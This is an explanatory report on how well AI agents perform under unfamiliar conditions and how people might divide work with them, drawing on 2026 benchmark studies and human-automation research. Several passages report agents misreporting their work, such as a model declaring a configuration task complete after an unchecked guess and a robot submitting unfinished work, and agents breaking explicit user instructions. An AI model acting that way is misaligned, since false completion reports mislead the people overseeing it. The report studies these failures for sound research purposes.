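# How people should divide work with AI agents that execute well but reason unreliably in unfamiliar situations

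## What does it mean to execute well but reason unreliably out of distribution?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for instance by running a command, editing a file or sending a message. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, software engineers were the first to use agents at scale, and their field still accounts for nearly half of the agent actions on the company's public interface. People often describe these agents as carrying out routine procedures dependably but misjudging situations unlike those in their training. That may no longer be true, since the models change from month to month. If it is, it bears directly on which parts of a job people should hand over to agents.

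The term "agent" has no agreed definition, as Anthropic acknowledges. Its study uses a practical one, an AI system with tools that let it take actions. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents, in which the model chooses the steps, from workflows, in which the model fills in steps that a programmer has ordered in advance.

### One task through the loop

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that work by typing commands. In one small task from the test set it uses, the agent is given a folder of log files, which are records that programs keep of their own activity. The agent must count the lines containing the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO and write the three counts into a small table.

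Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, handles a request like this. The software around the model, called the harness, first assembles a prompt containing the user's instruction, some standing instructions, a list of the available tools, the permissions in force and the folder the agent is working in. The harness sends this prompt to the model, which returns either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, which is one action through outside software.

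For the log files, the model might first request a command that lists the folder. The harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The model now has the file names, so it requests a search for ERROR, and the harness runs that and adds the result. After more searches, the model requests a command that writes the table. Finally, it returns a message with no tool call, such as "I have written the summary", and control passes back to the user. This task takes a handful of rounds, but Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it stops.

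The model has only the text in that growing prompt to work from. If a search returns a misleading number, the model bases its next decision on that number.

### Familiar and unfamiliar cases

Agents are good at the ordinary version of this chore partly because developers first train models on enormous quantities of text, which includes many examples of people listing folders and searching files. Anthropic therefore advises tool builders to keep a tool's format close to text that occurs naturally on the internet. Anthropic's coding agent used to make mistakes with file paths written relative to the current folder after it had moved to a different one. The mistakes stopped when engineers changed the tool to require full paths.

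Developers then train the model further by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that succeed. This works best where a program can judge the attempts, for example by running tests on code, and common procedures are easy to test in bulk. The loop also helps, because when the model mistypes a command, the error message appears in the prompt at the next step and the model can use it to try again.

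Practice of this kind raises success rates by more percentage points on ordinary tasks than on altered ones. Singh and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on 8,000 ordinary command-line tasks. Its success rate rose from 36.3% to 56.9% on ordinary test tasks, and from 7.1% to 11.1% on versions with one condition changed without notice. A second training method reached 68.7% and 26.3%, which still left a wide gap.

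A case is in distribution, or familiar, when it resembles the cases in a model's training, and out of distribution, or unfamiliar, when it differs from them in a way that matters for the right answer. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) counts any data that differ statistically from the training data as out of distribution. That definition is too broad for dividing up work, because nearly every real job differs from the training data somehow and most of the differences are harmless. Another survey, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), reports that language models tolerate mild shifts fairly well, but their performance can drop abruptly under severe ones, such as a switch to another language or to highly specialised jargon.

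The familiar log files use UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, in which each plain English letter takes up one byte. A search for ERROR finds the word by matching five particular bytes in a row. For the unfamiliar case, Singh and colleagues stored the same records in UTF-16, which puts an extra zero byte beside each letter. The words look the same on a screen that decodes the file properly, but the five bytes are no longer next to each other, so the search reports a count of zero without any error message.

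The researchers describe two runs on the altered files in which the agent first got counts of zero. In one, an agent built on GPT-5.4-mini inspected the raw bytes, identified the encoding, decoded the files and reported the correct counts of 4, 3 and 8. In the other, an agent built on the larger GPT-5.5 flagged the zeros as suspicious, repeated the same kind of search, and then reported that the logs contained none of the words. The researchers picked these two runs as illustrations, so the results don't show which model is better overall.

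They do show that an unfamiliar case need not involve unfamiliar facts. UTF-16 is an old, well-documented format, and GPT-5.4-mini decoded it without trouble once it inspected the file, but the format was unusual in a routine counting job. Unfamiliarity also depends on how the agent works, a point Singh and colleagues take from earlier research on novelty. An agent that checked the encoding of every file before searching it would have had no difficulty with this one.

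The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar situations can also move. When the same researchers replaced half of the training tasks with altered ones, Qwen3-8B's success rate on altered test tasks rose from 11.1% under ordinary training to 27.6%, and its score on ordinary tasks barely changed. Developers can make unfamiliar cases familiar through training if someone anticipates them in time.

### Correct steps, wrong problem

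Execution means carrying out a chosen step correctly, while framing means deciding what the problem is, which assumptions hold and what would count as success. In the failed run on the log files, the agent executed well. Every search ran as written and correctly counted the lines that contained the requested bytes. The mistake was in the framing, because the agent wrongly assumed how the files stored their text, and no individual command would have exposed that.

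Software engineers had a way of writing this down long before language models. *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) revives it from work by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson in the 1990s:

S, K ⊢ R

S is the specification, what the machine itself does. K is knowledge about the world the machine operates in. R is the requirement, the change somebody wants in that world. The symbol ⊢ means that S and K together guarantee R. In their example of a lift (elevator), the specification is to send the right control signal, and the requirement is that the lift arrives safely at the right floor. For the log files, S is "count the lines with these bytes and write down the totals", and the agent satisfied it. R is "the table shows how many errors there were". Satisfying S would achieve R only if each letter took up one byte. That belief belongs to K, and it was false.

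An agent failed in a related way on a puzzle in *CocoaBench* (2026), a test of general-purpose digital agents. It had to discover the hidden target arrangement of a sliding-tile puzzle and then solve the puzzle in the fewest moves. It did the hard part, finding the target and computing an optimal 28-move solution. But the task accepted only a clean run of the optimal moves, and the agent treated reaching the target as good enough, so it returned the wrong answer code. *CocoaBench* calls this "goal displacement", where an agent solves a simpler problem than the one it was set, and classes it as a planning error, which arises before execution or independently of it.

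*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 logged sessions between programmers and coding agents, using a language model to find and sort 16,118 episodes in which the programmer pushed back. Malformed commands and tool calls appeared in only 2.87% of these episodes. The agent had misread what the programmer wanted in 26.95%, and had misdiagnosed the technical situation in 11.56%. In one typical misreading, a programmer asked for pagination (separate pages to click through), and the agent built a page that scrolls endlessly, which is a reasonable design but not the one requested.

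The figures do not divide neatly into failures of execution and failures of reasoning. Faulty code, which is clearly a failure of execution, appeared in 17.82% of episodes. In the largest group, at 38.33%, agents broke an explicit instruction, which is hard to classify as either. (An episode could count in more than one group.) The method also captures only the problems that programmers complained about in the chat. Tang and colleagues point out that people often fix small coding errors themselves without mentioning them, so the true share of execution failures is probably higher than the recorded one.

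Agents may handle commands better than judgments partly because a bad command returns an error message, while building the wrong sort of page does not. Among the episodes whose ending was visible in the logs, agents corrected about a fifth of malformed commands unprompted, compared with roughly 3% of all problems.

People also cause some of the misframing. In 44.10% of the misread requests, the programmer had left out something important. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, regard this as unavoidable because people delegate in loose phrases like "fix a piece of code", which leave the agent to decide how to do the work. The agent then also frames the task, unless someone deliberately decides the framing themselves.

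### Measuring unfamiliarity from the outside

Determining how unfamiliar a task is to a model requires comparing the task with the model's training data. Outsiders cannot do this for a closed model, because its developer publishes neither the model nor the data.

Even access to the training data would not settle whether a task is out of distribution. The method in *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) searches a model's entire training text for passages close in meaning to the model's output, and treats a close match as a sign of low novelty. Raw similarity scores do not directly measure novelty, so the method has to calibrate them against a baseline. Two tasks can also read almost identically despite a hidden difference in how they are encoded.

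Researchers can be certain that an input is out of distribution if they train a small model themselves and know what is in its training data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a model trained from scratch on machine-written stories with essentially no spelling mistakes, then given misspelled words, which were out of distribution by construction. The result is clean, but it concerns a toy model. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that handle both images and text, estimates that for at least 90% of open models, the training data overlap with a set of unusual images by no more than 5%. It uses this as evidence about closed models, but that inference is only as strong as the assumption that their developers collect similar data.

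Most studies of agents therefore rely on a substitute, and there are three in common use.

The most controlled is to take a task the model already solves and change one thing about it. Singh and colleagues automated this. Their software starts from a successful run, lists the assumptions the run depended on, and breaks one of them while leaving the instruction and the grading untouched. It keeps the altered task only if the old reference solution now fails, an adapted one passes, and at least one of eight fresh attempts by a capable model succeeds. The measure is then a subtraction:

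adaptation gap = success rate on original tasks − success rate on altered tasks

All seven tested models scored lower on the altered versions. Because each pair shares everything except the change, a general increase in difficulty is unlikely to explain the drop. However, the drop does not prove that the altered case was missing from the training data. Plenty of Windows software writes UTF-16, for example, and some training sets surely include such files. The changes were also based on the habits of one model, GPT-5.5, although over 90% of the tested models' runs encountered the altered component.

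A second substitute is to use tasks that people created after the model's training data ended, so the model cannot have memorised the answers. But a new task can closely resemble many old ones, so it may still be familiar. This method also relies on the developer's stated cut-off date, and each test is useful only for a short time because the next model may train on it.

The third is to use tasks that untrained people solve easily. If someone with no preparation can solve a puzzle in a few minutes, a model that fails it is presumably not failing because it lacks specialist knowledge. But people have a lifetime of experience seeing and handling objects, so the model's failure may reflect poor reading of the picture rather than poor reasoning. Success is also ambiguous, because a developer can train a model on thousands of similar puzzles until they are familiar to it.

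### What people can do about it

Oversight is what people do to watch an agent's work and step in when it goes wrong. An approval gate is a point at which an action waits until a person or an automated check allows it. In an example from Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a user lets Claude read a calendar freely but requires approval before it sends an invitation. In a plan review, a person examines the agent's intended approach before the agent carries it out. In a result review, a person examines the finished work. An agent defers when it hands a decision to a person or another system instead of acting. For example, an agent filing travel expenses might have a hotel bill rejected for exceeding a limit, then stop to ask whether it should look up the company's policy.

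These forms of oversight would have differed greatly in how much they helped with the log files. Someone approving each command would have had no reason to refuse any, since every search was harmless. A plan to search the files and count the matches would also have looked sensible. A person reading the finished table might have questioned the three zeros, but only if they had some idea of what the logs should contain. If the weakness is real, who should frame the task, who should notice that a case is unfamiliar, and what should people check?

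## How large is the gap between execution and reasoning in 2026?

Most of the models that researchers tested in 2026 reasoned unreliably in unfamiliar situations, but the size of the weakness varied widely. When researchers changed one thing in an agent's surroundings without warning, a strong model's successes on one set of tasks fell by about a tenth, and a weaker model's fell by two-thirds. On a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games, the best score rose from under 1% to over 60% in about six months.

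### Breaking one assumption at a time

The task with UTF-16 log files comes from a larger collection that Singh and colleagues altered using AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), their software for breaking an agent's assumptions. GPT-5.5 attempts each ordinary task eight times, then reads the recorded runs and lists what the agent assumed about which files it would find, which tools would work, what it had permission to do and how programs would respond.

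One task asks the agent to read a file listing three software releases and create one configuration file for each. The original file has column names only on the first line, but the altered version repeats them just before the third release. A script that skips only the first line therefore treats the repeated line as a fourth release. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, initially produced four files in both runs that the researchers describe. In one run, it opened the input, found the repeated line and rebuilt the files correctly. In the other, it attributed the extra file to a blank line without checking the input, tried to delete a file under the wrong name, saw that there were still four files and reported the task complete.

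The researchers tested seven models on 345 pairs of original and altered tasks from three sources. Each model attempted every task five times through the same harness. The table gives success rates in percent, first on the original tasks and then on the altered ones.

| Model | Endless Terminals (140 pairs) | TB-Lite (118 pairs) | Terminal-Bench 2 (87 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
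| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |

The average adaptation gap (the first figure minus the second) was 30.7 percentage points on Endless Terminals, 26.0 on TB-Lite and 16.5 on Terminal-Bench 2. The gap on Terminal-Bench 2 is smaller partly because a model that solves only 21% of the original tasks cannot lose more than 21 points.

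Scores on the original tasks were a poor guide to which model would do best on the altered ones. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly higher than Kimi-2.6 on the original tasks but almost 13 points lower on the altered ones. Someone who chose between them by their original scores would have picked the worse agent for a workplace where things change.

Giving a model more time to reason helped in some cases. GPT-5.4-mini's success on the altered tasks rose from 41.5% at its lowest reasoning setting to 61.9% at its highest, and its gap shrank from 44.0 points to 32.6. Kimi-2.6 did best on altered tasks at a medium setting and got slightly worse with more reasoning.

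To see where runs went wrong, the researchers had GPT-5.5 label each step of the runs on Endless Terminals. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 noticed a problem about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of runs. GPT-5.5 then identified the cause in 78.5% of runs and found a way past it in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20. Grok-4.20 was also far more likely to repeat an approach that had already failed. It ran with its reasoning mode off, so the comparison doesn't show its best performance. Mistral-Large-3 completed only 57% of the runs in which it had identified the cause, against 96% for GPT-5.5, so the weaker models had trouble with execution as well.

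GPT-5.5 sometimes failed because it never ran the check that would have revealed the problem. In another task, it had to build a login service. A hidden setting in the environment pointed the service to a missing database file, so the program compiled but crashed when it started. One GPT-5.5 run started the finished program, saw the crash and fixed it. Another checked only that the program file existed, so it missed the crash.

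These percentages do not measure how often agents fail in everyday use, because of how the researchers selected the tasks. They kept only tasks that GPT-5.5 could solve both before and after the change, which excludes the cases it cannot handle at all and probably favours it in the comparison. They also kept only changes that defeat the original solution, which makes failure look more common, since many changes in an ordinary office would be harmless. They then sampled the final sets to cover a range of difficulty, estimated with two smaller models, and a range of realism, rated by GPT-5.5. It rated 72% of the changes as recognisable or documented conditions in real systems. Each task contained only one planned change and allowed at most 32 rounds, so agents could do worse on longer jobs with several surprises.

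### What happened when someone told the agent

Singh and colleagues ran the Endless Terminals tasks again with one addition. The instruction now stated exactly what had changed, without saying what to do about it. They measured how much of the lost performance came back:

recovery fraction = (success when told − success when not told) ÷ (success on original tasks − success when not told)

Suppose a model solves 90% of the original tasks and 60% of the altered ones, but 81% of the altered ones when told about the change. Telling it about the change recovers 21 of the 30 lost percentage points, or 70%. The actual average recovery across the seven models was 71.7%, with a range of 59.2% to 82.1%.

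So most of the loss came from having to discover and diagnose the change, and less from being unable to work under the new conditions. This is encouraging for anyone who shares work with an agent, since a person who knows that the log files come from an old Windows system can say so in one sentence. But the researchers knew which single fact would matter, and people at work rarely do. A colleague who knows many unusual things about the company's systems may not think of the relevant one, and the agent may not know to ask.

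### Stopping the search too early

An agent at a command line can usually get missing evidence with one more command, but a robot may have to cross the room and open a cupboard. *RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading commercial models by having them control a simulated robot, an arm on a wheeled base, in a series of kitchens. Each of the ten tasks hides something the robot needs to know, such as where an object is, what is written on the label under a mug, or the order in which a set of bolts will slide. The model can make up to 200 decisions. For each one, it receives three camera images and replies with one command to move the arm, drive the base, wait or give up. An attempt succeeds only if the robot presses a submit button when every part of the goal is in place, so the model also has to judge when the task is complete.

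Each model made 500 attempts, 50 per task. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 23.2% of them, Claude Opus 5.5 in 13.8%, GPT-6.1 Sol in 12.2%, Claude Fable 5.1 in 11.4% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 2.0%. Success varied widely by task. Astra opened a bolted puzzle box in 96% of attempts, but no model completed a task that involved searching a dark kitchen with a lamp.

Poor handling of objects could explain low scores like these, so the researchers tested the physical skills separately. They placed the robot directly in front of the target, provided the information that the full task would have hidden, and tested the three best models on 20 scenes for each of eight skills. Astra succeeded in 80% of these tests, Opus 5.5 in 81% and GPT-6.1 Sol in 72%. All three turned a cube over every time and placed objects on a counter at least 90% of the time, but opened drawers and cabinets only 30% to 60% of the time.

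Liu and colleagues then traced every unmet requirement in the failed attempts to the first error that the robot never repaired. They applied fixed rules to the simulator's records, such as checking whether the robot ever opened the compartment that held the target. The table gives the percentage of failures from each cause.

| First unrepaired error | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
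|---|---|---|---|
| Never obtained the necessary evidence | 43 | 43 | 46 |
| Had the evidence but decided wrongly | 23 | 31 | 25 |
| Failed at the physical action | 21 | 19 | 18 |
| Disturbed something else in the scene | 13 | 7 | 12 |

In the first group, the robot had rarely failed to see the hiding place. The unopened drawer or box had typically appeared in its camera images five or more times. The models also committed to choices too soon. When the task was to find the parcel with an unusual weight, the robot boxed most of the wrongly chosen parcels before it had done enough weighing to tell whether they were the odd ones.

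Execution and decision are harder to separate than they appear in the table. If a task needs five skills in a row and each works 80% of the time, only about a third of attempts will succeed even with perfect decisions. Clumsy handling also uses up decisions, and a model that runs short of them may leave cupboards closed, which the rules count as missing evidence. Attempts that ran out of decisions accounted for 19% of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures and 8% of Astra's. However, the models opened drawers and cabinets more reliably during the full tasks than in the isolated tests, succeeding with 75% to 90% of those they tried. The main finding also has good support from a test in which the researchers placed objects out of view or under covers. Success fell by 8 to 10 points, and all the additional failures were counted as missing evidence.

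The models differed in how well they could learn by experiment. On the puzzle box, the researchers sometimes covered the bolts, so the model had to try them and infer which one blocked which. Astra succeeded about 95% of the time with or without the cover. Opus 5.5's success rate fell from 94.4% to 36.8% with the cover, and in about half of its failures it pulled the same blocked bolt three or more times.

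A similar difficulty appears with still pictures. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, wrote 85 questions that nobody can answer at a glance. To answer one, a person might follow one rope through a tangle or count the separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph, looking back at the picture again and again. Three people averaged 96.1% correct. The best model in the study, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%.

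Agents that could write and run their own image-analysis programs did better, scoring 24.7% to 50.6%. But their programs often failed on realistic images, and the agents often missed the failures because they couldn't examine the images carefully enough to catch them. Zhang and colleagues published in July 2026, before Astra's release, so their figures do not cover the strongest model now available. Their questions are also hard because they require a model to keep extracting detail from a picture, which is a different skill from understanding what the user wants.

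### From under 1% to 62.7% on unfamiliar games

The strongest evidence against the premise comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small, hand-designed puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize. Players receive no instructions, so they have to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions they need compared with human players. When ARC Prize released the games in March 2026, the best model scored under 1%.

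The early failures fitted the premise closely. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 recorded attempts by the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the benchmark. Both could usually tell what a single action did, such as rotating an object, but they did not work out how that served the goal. They also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as the brick-breaking arcade game Breakout. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of another game in 37 actions with a false theory of what a click did. The theory happened to work on that level, so the model carried it into the second, where it failed.

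OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes part of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor performance to ARC Prize's standard harness. The model writes private reasoning before each action, but the harness discarded that reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work the game out again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

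OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the private reasoning and used compaction, which summarises the record when it grows too long instead of deleting the oldest part. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% by the same measure. The company has an interest in a higher score, but the settings are ordinary features that it offers customers.

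GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports its results on non-public games with two harnesses. The standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. Astra's best score with it was 62.7%. The Provider Adapter harness preserves Astra's private reasoning between moves and uses compaction, and Astra's best score rose to 99.9%, at a lower cost. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning setting at "none", and at its highest setting it needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels.

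Many news reports compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the non-public games, but Sol's figure came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement for a new model under unchanged conditions. The further rise to 99.9% came from changing the software around the model. According to TNW, a harness from the chip maker Nvidia had a comparable effect on Claude Opus 5, which went from scoring 30.2% to completing every level. People who try out an agent on unfamiliar work are therefore testing a model and a harness together, and a poor result may reflect the agent's memory more than its reasoning.

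These scores do not settle whether Astra reasons well in every new situation. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Practice on the public games, or on others like them, may have made this style of puzzle familiar. The same model failed more than three-quarters of its attempts in the simulated kitchens. Lost memory is unlikely to be the main reason, because the kitchen harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and dropped only the older images. But unlike in the games, the robot has to interpret camera images and handle objects, and it cannot undo some of its mistakes.

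### The 2025 dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Researchers were already arguing in 2025 about whether a low score reflects a weakness in the model or a flaw in the test. That June, Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on puzzles of increasing length. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. The models solved the short versions, but their accuracy fell to zero as the number of disks grew. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, even though the puzzles were harder. Giving them the correct method made little difference.

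Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He objected that the test made the models write out every move, so the longest solutions exceeded their output limits, and that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. When he asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, the models wrote it correctly. Later that summer, Zhao Song, Song Yue and Jiahao Zhang let models run Python code on the Apple puzzles, and the reasoning models then outperformed ordinary ones at every level of difficulty.

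Output limits cannot explain the whole collapse, because accuracy was already falling steeply at around eight disks, where the 255-move solution fits easily within those limits. The Apple team showed that models of that time made mistakes when they carried out a long procedure without code. This was a failure of execution, since the models had been given the method. The replies showed that the same models could use a program to carry out the procedure, as an agent would.

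The Tower of Hanoi is also among the best-known exercises in programming, so neither result is strong evidence about unfamiliar cases. A less famous but more relevant finding from the Apple study is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about a hundred moves in a Tower of Hanoi before its first mistake, but only about four in a river-crossing puzzle. The team suspected that longer river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web.

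### Why a learned method may not carry over

Practising a sound method on familiar problems may not prepare a model to apply it to unfamiliar ones. Liu and colleagues trained π0.5, a robot-control model, on 5,000 successful demonstrations and then tested it in kitchens with new styles and arrangements. It succeeded in 2% of attempts at the puzzle box and in none at the other nine tasks. But π0.5 keeps no memory of earlier steps, so unfamiliarity may not be the only reason it failed.

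Pang and Wang (2026) ran a cleaner experiment in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Each problem gave the model a short program and its output, a string of digits, and asked for two different inputs that would produce that output. The training outputs had four to six digits. The test problems used programs the model had never seen, and some also had longer outputs, asked for more answers or changed the length of the string.

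There are two ways to attack such a problem. The model can work backwards through the program, which the researchers call derivation, or it can guess whole strings and check them, which they call enumeration. They explain the difference by how much information the solver has to find:

D = log₂(possible answers ÷ correct answers)

A six-digit string has a million possible values, so if only one is correct, D is about 20 bits. Deriving one digit provides about 3.3 bits, so six such steps determine the whole string. Ruling out one wrong string provides almost no information. With ten digits, deriving the string takes four more steps, while enumerating the candidates means going through a list 10,000 times as long.

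On new programs like those in training, the model used derivation 85% of the time and was about 90% accurate. On the three harder kinds of test, derivation fell below 50%, and the model started guessing whole strings, often until it ran out of space. When the programs changed the length of the string, accuracy was 6%. So the model had a good method but used it less on the problems where it was most needed. Pang and Wang could often predict the model's method from its internal state before it wrote any reasoning, which suggests that it was not choosing the method by examining the problem.

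Mixing in training problems that have only one correct input almost doubled the use of derivation on the harder tests and raised accuracy. Adding too many of these problems backfired. The model then used derivation most often, but it made more arithmetic mistakes and had less practice at finding several answers. These results come from one small model solving artificial puzzles, so they show one way training can fail, but not how often the leading models fail this way.

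### Failures that disappeared within a month

Rules with exceptions inside exceptions are common in law and insurance, and a model can misapply them even when it interprets every word correctly. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested models on 225 such cases. One set used a specimen insurance policy for building projects. The policy does not pay for damage that builders cause only to reach a defective part. Projects worth at least £100 million are covered for this damage unless the defect was in the design, and projects worth at least £500 million are covered even if it was. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 wrongly refused a claim from a £500 million project with a design defect.

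In March, Claude Opus 4.6 got seven of 68 cases wrong on an invented law about certifying spacecraft crews. The researchers ran those seven cases ten more times each, and it was wrong all 70 times, so asking again and taking the majority answer would not have helped. A prompt they wrote to correct this mistake reduced wrongful refusals from seven to four but introduced 20 wrongful approvals.

In April, the researchers repeated the tests with the same prompts and model names. Opus 4.6 now got 67 of the 68 spacecraft cases right. GPT-5.4 had missed two of 58 insurance cases in the earlier test, but now answered all 74 cases in an enlarged set correctly. Neither developer had announced a new version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 correct spacecraft cases to 60, a difference small enough to be chance.

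Simpson and colleagues work for a company that sells a competing product, which uses a language model to turn rules into formal logic and a conventional program to apply them. Its perfect score on these cases means little, because the formal rules it runs also define the correct answers. The change between March and April does not depend on that product, though, and it matters to anyone who has used a test to decide what to delegate, because the results can go out of date while the model's name stays the same.

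### Which parts of the premise hold

Agents execute command-line work well. On the Endless Terminals set, four of the seven models solved at least 89% of the ordinary tasks. Robots execute less well and still have trouble with drawers.

How reliably AI agents reason in unfamiliar situations depends heavily on the model. On the altered Endless Terminals tasks, GPT-OSS-120B, Grok-4.20 and Mistral-Large-3 lost between half and two-thirds of their original successes, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi-2.6 and GPT-5.5 lost between a sixth and a quarter. Even the smaller loss is serious for unsupervised work, but the latter three models still succeeded about three times in four under conditions that the researchers designed to defeat the usual approach.

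The premise that agents execute well but reason unreliably in unfamiliar situations does not quite fit GPT-6 Astra. Singh and colleagues did not test Astra, so its gap on command-line work is unknown. On the puzzle games and the covered puzzle box, it inferred hidden rules from its own experiments very well. In the kitchens it did badly, mainly because it stopped looking too soon, and it usually submitted the unfinished work anyway. Only 27% of its submissions were correct. Its main weakness there seems to be judging whether it has enough evidence, which is part of framing.

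This picture will soon be out of date. GPT-5.5 was a leading model in the spring, and by September Astra had raised the best ARC-AGI-3 score from below 1% to 62.7% on the same harness. Progress has been less even elsewhere, as the kitchens show. To learn what its agent can handle, an organisation would do better to keep a small set of awkward cases from its own work and rerun them whenever the model or harness changes than to rely on published scores.

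## What are the ways to divide the work?

An early approach, which predates language models, was to give people and machines the work each does best. The best-known version is a list of eleven short statements comparing the two in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Henneman, Frick and colleagues, 1951). Later researchers called it Fitts's list, after the psychologist Paul Fitts, who edited the report. The team judged people better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts, generalising from particular cases and exercising judgement. They judged machines better at quick and precise responses, repetitive work, calculation and doing many things at once.

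This is close to the modern advice to let an agent execute while a person does the thinking. De Winter and Dodou (2011) observed in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* that researchers were still citing the list sixty years later, even though others had proposed many more elaborate methods. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) traces the list's nickname, MABA-MABA, to the phrases "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

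A list of strengths can go out of date, though. This one includes improvising as a human strength, but GPT-5.4-mini worked out on its own how to read the UTF-16 log files.

The list also assigns each task entirely to either the person or the machine. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a finer division, a ten-level scale, in their work on remote control of undersea equipment. At the lowest level, the person does everything. Around the middle, the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves. One level higher, it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. At the highest level, it decides and acts without involving anyone.

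In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens added that the level of automation can differ across four stages of work: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An organisation could therefore fully automate carrying out actions but leave choosing them almost entirely to people. These scales describe how much a machine does, but not how to choose a level.

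### What a list of tasks leaves out

Suppose a company asks an agent to move 20,000 invoice records from an old accounting system to a new one. The company's bookkeeper followed an unwritten rule for one packaging supplier. If an invoice number ended in C, the record was a credit note, meaning that the supplier owed the company money. The old system couldn't store negative amounts, so the bookkeeper entered these credits as positive amounts and subtracted them by hand before paying the supplier each month.

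If the supplier has billed £1,000 and owes £200 back, the company should pay £800. But if an agent assumes every record is a bill and copies both, the new system will show a debt of £1,200, even though the agent executed every step correctly.

Dekker and Woods (2002) argue in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* that deciding "who does what" cannot work as a method, because automating one part of a job changes the human work that remains and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. In the example, the bookkeeper corrected the packaging account while paying suppliers each month. Those payments seem like work for a machine on Fitts's list because they are repetitive. If the new system makes them automatically, the company loses the correction without having decided to drop it.

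Dekker and Woods would rather ask how to make people and machines "get along together". Christoffersen and Woods (2002) partly answer this in *How to make automated systems team players*, arguing that users need to be able to see what an automated system is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily when they notice a problem. Both abilities would help the bookkeeper, but only if she recognises that something is wrong.

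### Five roles for the user

Similar scales now exist for AI agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. It illustrates all five with one request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release, and keeps the agent's model and tools the same.

| User's role | What the agent does | How the user stays involved |
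|---|---|---|
| Operator | Suggests searches, summaries and code | Plans the research and directs every step |
| Collaborator | Drafts a plan and takes on some of the tasks, such as reading reports | Edits the plan, keeps other tasks and can take over at any time |
| Consultant | Leads the research and asks for advice on its direction | Comments, pauses the work and requests changes |
| Approver | Makes the routine choices and asks only about obstacles or consequential actions | Provides passwords, and approves or rejects proposals |
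| Observer | Does the whole job and works around obstacles | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a weaker one work alone on simple, well-defined tasks. Organisations therefore do not have to give an agent more freedom just because a new model scores higher on a benchmark.

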